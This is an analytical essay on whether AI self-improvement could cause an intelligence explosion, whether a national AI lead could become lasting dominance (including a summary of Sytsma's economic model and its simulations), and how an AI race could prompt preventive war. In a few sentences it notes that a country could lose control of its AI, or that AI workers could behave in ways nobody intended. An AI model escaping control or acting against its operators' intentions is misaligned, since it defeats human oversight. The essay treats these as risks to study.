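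In equations that treat progress as continuous, any *r* above 1 produces infinite quality at a definite date. Real developers have to finish one system before it can help build the next, and Ord shows that this delay changes the result. He calls the time needed to go once around a loop its generation time, and proves that stepwise growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough. If generation times have a minimum, quality cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement per round.

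In practice this may not be very reassuring. In the example where *r* is 2, if a better AI can take over the research only once every three months, quality no longer becomes infinite after 20 months. But it still reaches about 28 times its starting level after 21 months, 9,000 times after 30 and two million times after 33. If nothing else stops the explosion, the delay postpones it by about a year.

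Ord finds it plausible that each generation of AI would improve on the last by a fixed proportion, and that the time between generations would shrink to some minimum. In that case, progress would speed up while AI took over the research from people, continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off. He stresses that this could still be dangerous, because research at a constant ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

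He also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited period, because the conditions for one depend on the whole future course of the returns. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats both the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research as changing over time. An *r* of 1.2 this year would be evidence for acceleration, but it wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration would last. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which are at least easier to define than intelligence.

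### How much AI research AI does now

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work and found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. AI's share of the work can grow a lot while progress speeds up only modestly, if the remaining human tasks or the wait for experiments delay everything else.

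Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the feedback loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point makes AI research about 15% more productive.

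Cunningham and colleagues calculate the current strength of the feedback from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points by which Anthropic's models had improved since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and get about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by about 47%, less than the roughly 100% needed to sustain acceleration. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it appears to be getting stronger.

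That conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2–4% per point. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold. And if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

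Other evidence suggests that AI is contributing more to AI research, but doesn't show how much faster research has become. When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company could have used those chips for experiments, so the increase shows how much it values the help. But the share may have started near zero, and OpenAI did not say how large it had become.

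AI may also speed up some kinds of research without speeding up the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress in work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. An AI that is very good at these tasks could improve its successors at the same tasks while staying poor at choosing research directions or learning in unfamiliar surroundings. This feedback loop might not produce superintelligence. But they also say that narrow progress might lead to broader progress, for example if AI discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

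### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were about evenly split on whether AI improving AI would amount to an intelligence explosion, and that opinion had hardly changed since 2016.

David Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" makes one of the most detailed cases for doubting that AI will rapidly improve itself. He argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and that the evidence we have points the other way. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

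Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. But every row of the table above includes this rising difficulty, even the rows where progress is explosive. With *r* at 2, each doubling still takes 41% more effort than the last, and progress accelerates only because the AI workforce grows by 100%. The objection therefore holds only if difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and the estimates of *r* do not settle whether it does.

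Thorstad's chess example depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so although programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, their odds of beating a given player have grown exponentially. A feedback loop depends on how much research an AI gets done, which neither scale measures. Neither Thorstad's example nor Ord's reply therefore shows whether the returns to intelligence are low or high.

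The objection about slow steps is harder to answer. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. Each spurt might look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

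Experiments are the most obvious slow step. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a company ran a thousand times as many AI researchers without adding chips, they would all have to share the same computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, looked for evidence of how easily researchers can substitute for chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive.

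Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so faster research could speed up the next round of experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that algorithms used in the first stage of training had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If the best new ideas help only in larger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making gains.

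Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well without more chips. A large number of automated researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might look for such algorithms and find more of them. Nobody knows whether they would, because no developer has yet been in that position.

The number of chips is unlikely to stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This economic feedback loop is slower than the software loop and depends on local politics as well as engineering. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

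### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring rapid change even without runaway feedback. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimate, the efficiency of running AI improves about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these gains could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. They expect AI to eventually contribute as much to research as people do, after which the growth of AI would drive the growth of total research effort.

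A century of growth at 4% a year multiplies research effort by about 50. If AI research effort started equal to that of human researchers and grew 25-fold a year, it would produce the same increase in about 15 months. If its growth slowed to twelvefold a year, it would take about 19 months. The increase would therefore still come quickly even if the growth estimates were much too optimistic. In their summary of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse say their forecast would hold even if there were no software feedback loop and computing power soon stopped growing.

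The weak point in the argument is the step from research effort to technology. Fifty times as many chemists with the same number of laboratories would not make discoveries fifty times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development. Their forecast depends on how many important problems mainly require thinking and simulation, and on how quickly AI could build laboratories for the rest.

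The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a later step, from better AI to rapid economic and social change. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and adopting them. They argue that adoption sets the pace of economic and social change and usually takes decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around electric motors. They argue that safety rules, habits and the need to learn from experience would similarly slow AI adoption.

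Figures on business use support their view so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

But a feedback loop in AI research needs very little adoption. A company that builds a model can use it to develop the next one without waiting for customers, regulators or other companies. OpenAI's hundredfold shift of computing power toward AI coding took six months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against sudden change in the economy than against sudden progress inside a laboratory.

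Rapid invention could be dangerous even if adoption is slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that institutions would fall behind the technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how long organisations take to change, a government could face a rival's much more capable AI, or its own, with rules and procedures it wrote for earlier systems.

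## Whether a lead could become lasting dominance

A government with outdated rules could lose markets, secrets and even wars to a rival with better AI and still keep its independence. A decisive strategic advantage, as Nick Bostrom defines it, requires much greater superiority, enough for "complete world domination", but it does not have to last. A lead becomes lasting dominance only if it grows very large and rivals then fail to close it.

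The usual routes to such an advantage are new weapons, cyber operations, superior planning and faster economic growth.

### Weapons, hacking and planning

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". People who make such predictions reason that huge numbers of AI workers would speed up technology and the economy, and that this superiority would turn into military power.

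In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts the last step because armies quickly find answers to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones by investing in jamming equipment and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its machines. Factory output would then limit what the AI could achieve. If Weisiger is right, the weapons route depends on economic growth as well as invention.

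Weisiger considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AI to outperform people by a wide margin. But he notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and never disabled the country, and that an AI has no reliable way into a system with no network connection. He wrote in November 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos, and AI has since become much better at finding software flaws. That makes the Russian precedent less reassuring, though it doesn't help an attacker reach a disconnected machine. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws, if their own AI is not too far behind.

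Even a far more intelligent planner cannot reliably outguess an opponent who acts unpredictably. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can expect to win more than a third of the rounds against an opponent who chooses at random. Armies also avoid being predictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and Weisiger notes that the German army could have been surrounded if the Allies had realised sooner. An AI might have identified the same plan as the best available, but it would still have risked defeat. The argument is weaker if the AI finds an option that its opponent has never considered, since randomising among known moves does not protect against it.

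James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents could survive even a superintelligence, and his argument applies to all three routes. Weisiger similarly finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

The attacker needs near-perfect results. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9% chance against each.

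The chances might not be independent, however, because a sensor that could reliably find one submarine could probably find the other nine. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI could make it much easier to locate submarines, missiles and warheads. Fearon's case is therefore strong as long as hiding stays easier than finding, which nobody can guarantee. Even an attacker with excellent sensors would have good reason to be cautious, because it could not rehearse the whole operation against its real target and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

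Deterrence also protects only some of what countries value. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but much less so over export markets or a distant ally. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons. A leader could therefore gain great influence over the rest of the world while leaving its nuclear rivals alone. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition, though a small country would see little difference.

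### Why the form of growth matters

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. As Sytsma (2026) summarises the argument in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a country that grows faster than others could gain strategic dominance in practice through economic scale alone. If a country produced a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce more than all the others combined within five years.

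That example assumes that the others never learn to grow at 30%. More surprisingly, a country could fall far behind even if it followed exactly the same path as the leader a year later, depending on the form of growth.

If the follower is one year behind the leader and both economies grow steadily at 30% a year, the leader's economy is always 1.3 times as large as the follower's. The leader's relative advantage therefore doesn't grow over time.

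Now suppose that growth keeps accelerating, and that the leader's output is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula would give infinite output. The follower is one year behind, so its output is 1/(*T* − *t* + 1). The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is 1 + 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises as *T* approaches. For a lag of *L* years, the ratio is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

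| Time remaining before *T* | Steady 30% growth, one-year lag | Accelerating growth, one-year lag | Accelerating growth, three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| A tenth of a year | 1.3 | 11 | 3.5 |

In the third column, the ratio rises even though the follower makes no mistakes, because the follower is at an earlier, slower point on a curve that keeps getting steeper. To stop the ratio from rising, it would have to shorten its lag in proportion to the time left before *T*.

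No real economy can follow this curve to the end, so the outcome also depends on what happens when the leader reaches a limit. Suppose the leader stops growing a tenth of a year before *T*, when it is 11 times as large as the follower. If nothing holds the follower back, it continues along the same curve and catches up one year later. Accelerating growth can therefore turn a small lead into a very large one, but it doesn't by itself make the lead last. For that, the leader would have to find further sources of growth that the follower could not reach, or use its brief superiority to hold the follower back. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use that advantage to hold its rivals back.

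### A model of economic dominance

In a report for RAND, Sytsma asks when economic feedback alone could make a lead self-reinforcing. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which feedback keeps widening the leader's gap so that the follower cannot catch up in time to matter. The term describes the leader's ability to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

His model compares two countries or blocs and follows three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more AI the leader puts to work in its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI needs. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two sides are equal. Once a temporary head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

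- Change in *x* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- Change in *z* = λ<sub>z</sub>*z* + ρ*x* − τ × (any excess of *z* over *h*)
- Change in *h* = λ<sub>h</sub>*h* + μ*y*

Here *y* is the income gap, which equals *x* + *z* when hardware is plentiful and investment has fully adjusted. Each of the three λs is the rate at which one gap would grow or shrink on its own. If λ<sub>x</sub> is −0.14, imitation halves the technology gap in about five years. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

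The other symbols measure how the gaps affect one another. β is how much a country learns about improving AI by using it widely, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. τ is how much a hardware shortage limits deployment, and μ is how readily extra income becomes extra hardware.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and both λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are −0.2, so that each gap would shrink on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, they eventually grow by about 10% a year. In general, when both λs are negative, the leader pulls away if βρ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Because of it, a leader could pull away from its rivals even if they copy its technology and AI never improves itself.

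Even when hardware is short, a richer leader can pull away by buying more of it, using more AI, learning from that use and becoming richer still. This happens if βμ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ). Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003, based on spending in late 2025, to 0.1, for a wartime mobilisation. With λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>h</sub> at −0.2, the leader pulls away at wartime spending if β is above 0.2. At the lowest value of μ, β would have to be above 13, and Sytsma never lets it exceed 1. On these figures, the leader can pull away this way only if investment rises far above its late 2025 level.

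The speed of investment and the supply of hardware give the model its four cases.

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adjusts quickly | The leader pulls away if AI improves itself strongly enough, or if use and learning reinforce each other enough | The leader pulls away if its extra income buys hardware fast enough to keep the loop going |
| Investment adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but incomes diverge more slowly | Technology, hardware and investment can all reinforce one another, with delays |

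### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the other half. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

The gaps tended to close in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% they tended to widen, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. Doing that in 20 years requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire economy on hardware by using a tenth of its own income.

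A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. With slow investment, it rose from 39% to 58%. But the share of runs in which the gaps tended to close hardly changed. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows, while the length of the head start mostly affects how large the lead becomes within 20 years.

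The 51% figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for λ<sub>x</sub>, so it is not a forecast. He drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that AI improved itself in about 2,500 of the runs. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of those runs (about 78%), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). The main cause in 80 of those 82 was the loop that turns income into hardware, and in the other two it was the flywheel. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the model is therefore evidence against extreme economic dominance.

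The top of that range depends on a guess about secrecy. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research could speed up software progress three to six times. He assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. These assumptions give a λ<sub>x</sub> of about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the speed-up, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

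The equations also make large gaps grow very quickly. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling of a gap squares the ratio between the leader and its rival, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. Sytsma acknowledges that if rivals caught up faster as the gap widened, the lead could become very large but limited instead of growing forever. Real rivals may well do so, since they have more to copy and more reason to copy it when they are far behind.

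He then tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it acted only once the leader was five times as rich. A denial policy restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the expansion of its hardware. A containment policy uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

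| Policy | AI improves itself | AI does not improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Even strong denial usually fails against self-improving AI, and when it fails it delays the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. If it begins much earlier, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. The high success rates in the last column come from only about 80 runs. They also depend on the assumption that a follower can restrict the leader's chip supply. It is hard to imagine China doing this today, since the United States and its allies control most advanced chipmaking technology. China's best equivalent would probably be to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that many high-technology industries need.

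Two other assumptions limit what the model can show. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never holds the leader back. Sytsma found that relaxing this assumption would change the size and timing of the gap but would not necessarily prevent one. He also assumes that nobody loses control of the AI, but a country that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone, however far ahead its economy had been.

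### Whether rivals would keep up

People who expect the first AGI to win everything seem to imagine a particular level of capability that gives its owner power over anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step gives that much power. A side at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case the winner must be far ahead as well as first. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that AI is rather unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

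How much time a leader needs to gain 15 levels depends on the speed of progress. If each level takes three months, the follower has to be almost four years behind, but if each takes a week, 15 weeks is enough. The objection is therefore very strong if AI keeps improving at a moderate pace, but much weaker during an intelligence explosion.

A rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's model weights, however fast the leader is advancing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that people generally put the leading AI companies at level two or three, and they doubt that a few months' work could raise a company to four or five. Unless security improves, a government that wants a leading model's weights can probably get them.

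A stolen model still needs chips to run on. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI.) If both countries devoted their entire share to running the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies. If the copies were doing AI research, the country with more of them would probably pull ahead again. A stolen model also goes out of date, so during very rapid progress a thief would have to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

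Imitation has kept the lag short even without theft. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead over China at two to three months, down from more than a year, but gives no method for measuring it. Erich Grunewald estimated "several months", and Anthropic expected others to take six to 18 months to match Mythos. Because many of China's best models are open, these figures also roughly indicate how far open models trail the best closed ones. A lag of a few months therefore applies to anyone with enough chips, not only China.

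Such a lag may be a poor guide to the future, because rivals have been able to distill models that the leaders sold to the public. A company could prevent this by keeping its best AI for its own research, though it would give up the revenue from selling it. Even if the lag stayed at three months, the gap in capability could grow, as the table of growth rates shows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to expect followers to keep up. If each increase in computing power and data brings a smaller gain, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. They accept that AI that improves its own algorithms could reverse this. Sytsma's λ<sub>x</sub> is positive only if that happens and the leader can keep enough of the benefit to itself.

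### A race without a finish line

The Cipher Brief article argues that AI has "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". If so, it makes little sense to talk of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race needs a clear end point, which is why they say there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think a decisive strategic advantage would be such an end point. If AI cannot provide that advantage, coming second is much less frightening, because the others can resist the leader together and may eventually catch up.

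The lack of a threshold counts against the belief that whoever first builds AGI wins, but it does not show that every lead is temporary. In Sytsma's model, the follower's chance of catching up shrinks gradually as the gap widens, rather than vanishing with a particular invention. Catching up can still become impossible, and neither side may notice when it does.

The article also argues that economic advantage comes from being first to spread AI through industry, rather than first to invent it, and that China is probably ahead in this. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. The robot installations are stronger evidence than the user and download counts, which indicate little about productivity.

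Sytsma's simulations leave this possibility out because his leader never starts behind in anything, but his equations can handle it. In the earlier example with plentiful hardware and both β and ρ at 0.3, suppose that one country's AI is 1.2 times as good but its rival uses 1.35 times as much AI. The rival's advantage is larger, so it eventually pulls ahead in both quality and use. If hardware were scarce, the result could reverse, since the United States has far more computing power. A country with the best AI might therefore lose an economic race to one that uses slightly worse AI more widely, if the second country can get enough chips.

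### How a leader could lose influence

Even with a large technical lead, a country has to turn its AI into wealth, military strength or influence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that this would not happen automatically. The AI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and for some tasks it might never do so.

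CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. The last two could easily hurt the leader more than the follower, which could watch and adopt only what worked. The first country to put millions of AI workers into its economy would be the first to face mass unemployment if those workers replaced people, and the first to suffer if they behaved in ways nobody intended.

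CNAS's advice to American officials points to other weaknesses in a leader's position. It recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, so that cohesion does not deteriorate at home or abroad, and urges the United States to avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' choices. Governments that dislike a leader's terms may accept a somewhat worse system from its rival, as buyers of cheap Chinese models already do. The leader would then lose customers and allies even though its technology was still ahead.

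The same report advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice would be pointless if CNAS expected the first country with AGI to become unassailable immediately. American officials who follow it should assume that China would do the same if the United States got AGI first.

### When a lead would last

A lead of months would probably have to meet several conditions before it became lasting dominance:

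- AI improves itself strongly enough that the same delay costs the follower more and more.
- The leader keeps much of the benefit to itself, despite spies, distillation and open models.
- It has enough chips, energy and factories to turn better software into output or weapons.
- It keeps control of its AI and enough political support to go on using it.
- It finds a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons, or becomes so much richer that they no longer give those rivals much influence.
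- It stays ahead when its own growth slows.

These conditions do not all depend on one another. Wartime levels of investment might partly make up for weak self-improvement, as they did in 80 of Sytsma's runs. Such a lead would grow more slowly, however, giving rivals more time to respond. Secrecy matters most when rivals already have the chips to use what they steal.

The second condition looks hardest to meet now, since the companies sell access to their best models and probably could not keep a determined government from stealing them. A leader could meet it more easily if it stopped releasing its best systems and greatly improved its security. The final condition is partly a matter of choice. On the simple growth curve, a leader that met all the others but stopped growing and left its rivals alone would lose its lead in as many months as it had been ahead.

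## How a race could lead to war

A state that is behind in the race cannot count on the leader to stop growing stronger, so it may want to attack while it still has a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive war, meaning one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state may start one against a rival that has done nothing hostile but is on course to become too strong to resist.

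### Why promises may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some division of the stakes to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer was that a state gaining power cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. Building on this point in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power explain many wars that seem to have other causes.

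Suppose two states are bargaining over something worth 1 a year forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only 10% next year, and the winner keeps the prize permanently. War would leave each side worse off by 0.1 a year, a loss worth 1 today.

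Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so from then on its rival can keep the whole prize each year without provoking an attack. The most the declining state can get by waiting is all of this year's prize, which is worth 1, so it attacks now.

Both states would do better to share the prize equally forever, since each would get 5 instead of the 4 it expects from war. The rising state would gladly promise this, but both sides know that next year it could break the promise without risk. War can therefore follow even if neither side misunderstands the other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

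A slower decline would not have the same effect. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, a war next year would still be worth 3.5 to it, and its rival would have to keep offering it that much. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than fighting now. The two options would be equal if its chance of winning fell to about 43%.

*AI and International Security*, a paper OpenAI published in February 2026 (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues), makes the same distinction for AI. It considers two countries, one of which is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the follower loses by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If a small increase in resources can bring a sudden jump in capability, the follower has a much stronger reason to attack.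 Governments now face something close to the paper's intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary elsewhere.

The paper draws on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom felt confident predicting the outcome. One of its examples shows how early the fear of decline could begin. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the following decade would bring a century of progress. When the last of the twelve missile submarines the United States is now planning entered service, science would already be fifty years beyond what its designers had expected by the end of its life. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents would survive. He may be right, but a government that doubted it would have a motive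 to act while its submarines were still hard to find.

### Doubt, and the price of fighting a nuclear power

War did little damage in the example above. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the expected damage to 0.45 a year, or 4.5 in total, fighting now is worth only 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The declining state will then wait as long as its rival lets it have more than half of this year's prize, even though it expects to get nothing afterwards. With these chances of winning, war stops being attractive once the expected damage reaches 0.4 a year.

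The total cost of 4.5 could represent a 10% risk of a nuclear war that costs 45, more than four times the value of the whole prize. Nuclear weapons then prevent the attack only if the attacker takes that risk seriously. A leader who put the risk at 2% would expect a cost of 0.9 and would be in roughly the same position as in the first example.

Leaders may also doubt that superintelligence is coming. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning a war might either collapse to 10% next year or stay at 50%. Suppose also that war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 a year, and that its rival will concede the whole prize this year but no more than it must later. Waiting is then worth 1 if the collapse comes and 4.6 if it does not, while fighting now is worth 4 either way. The state therefore attacks if it thinks a collapse is more than 17% likely. The table repeats the calculation for wars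 that reduce the payoff by more.

| Cost of war per year | Value of fighting now | How likely a collapse must seem before the state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | more than 17% |
| 0.2 | 3 | more than 26% |
| 0.3 | 2 | more than 44% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | it waits even if certain |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that a government would have to be very confident about superintelligence before it reacted with force. The table supports them when the government would lose a lot in a war, but when it expects to lose little, a modest suspicion is enough for it to use force.

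Preventive war is less likely if policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on data centres. They add that many American security analysts already know these arguments and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. This is good reason to expect espionage and contingency plans, but a head of government would need more conviction to order an attack than an analyst needs to plan one.

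Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over seemingly harmless activity, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. But they also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. That precedent is only partly alarming, because President Kennedy had photographs of Soviet missiles and still chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Evidence of an intelligence explosion inside a rival's data centre would probably be much harder to interpret, which would give a cautious leader more reason to hesitate but also make it harder for a frightened leader to check whether his fears were justified.

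### Misjudged strength

States can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. Fearon observed in 1995 that each state knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and often has reasons to mislead.

If two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and war would inflict losses of 0.1 a year on each, a state that gives itself a 50% chance of winning will accept any bargain worth at least 0.4 a year. Two such states can therefore agree on any split between 40–60 and 60–40. If each gives itself a 65% chance, each demands at least 0.55 a year, and no division of the prize can satisfy both.

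AI makes this kind of disagreement more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces. It would then overestimate its strength, and its enemy could not reveal the hack without losing the advantage.

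Pruet and colleagues add that AI could make an important discovery inside a small data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing. A sufficiently capable AI might also rediscover a rival's military secrets from physics and mathematics alone, without any spying. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, and kept it secret for years until others found it independently. Governments could therefore become less sure of both their rivals' strengths and their own protection.

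Better AI might also reduce these dangers. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control agreements, reduce human errors of judgement and even let countries make binding commitments. Binding commitments would remove the cause of war in the worked example. But the rivals would have to make them before one side pulled far ahead, because the leader would then have little reason to accept any.

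### Shorter decisions and nuclear command

If an attack can unfold faster than people can respond, a commander who waits for human approval may lose forces before using them. Each side then has a reason to automate more of its response, and once both have done so, people have less time to notice a false alarm. A race makes this worse by speeding up the development of military AI, which leaves less time to learn how the systems fail.

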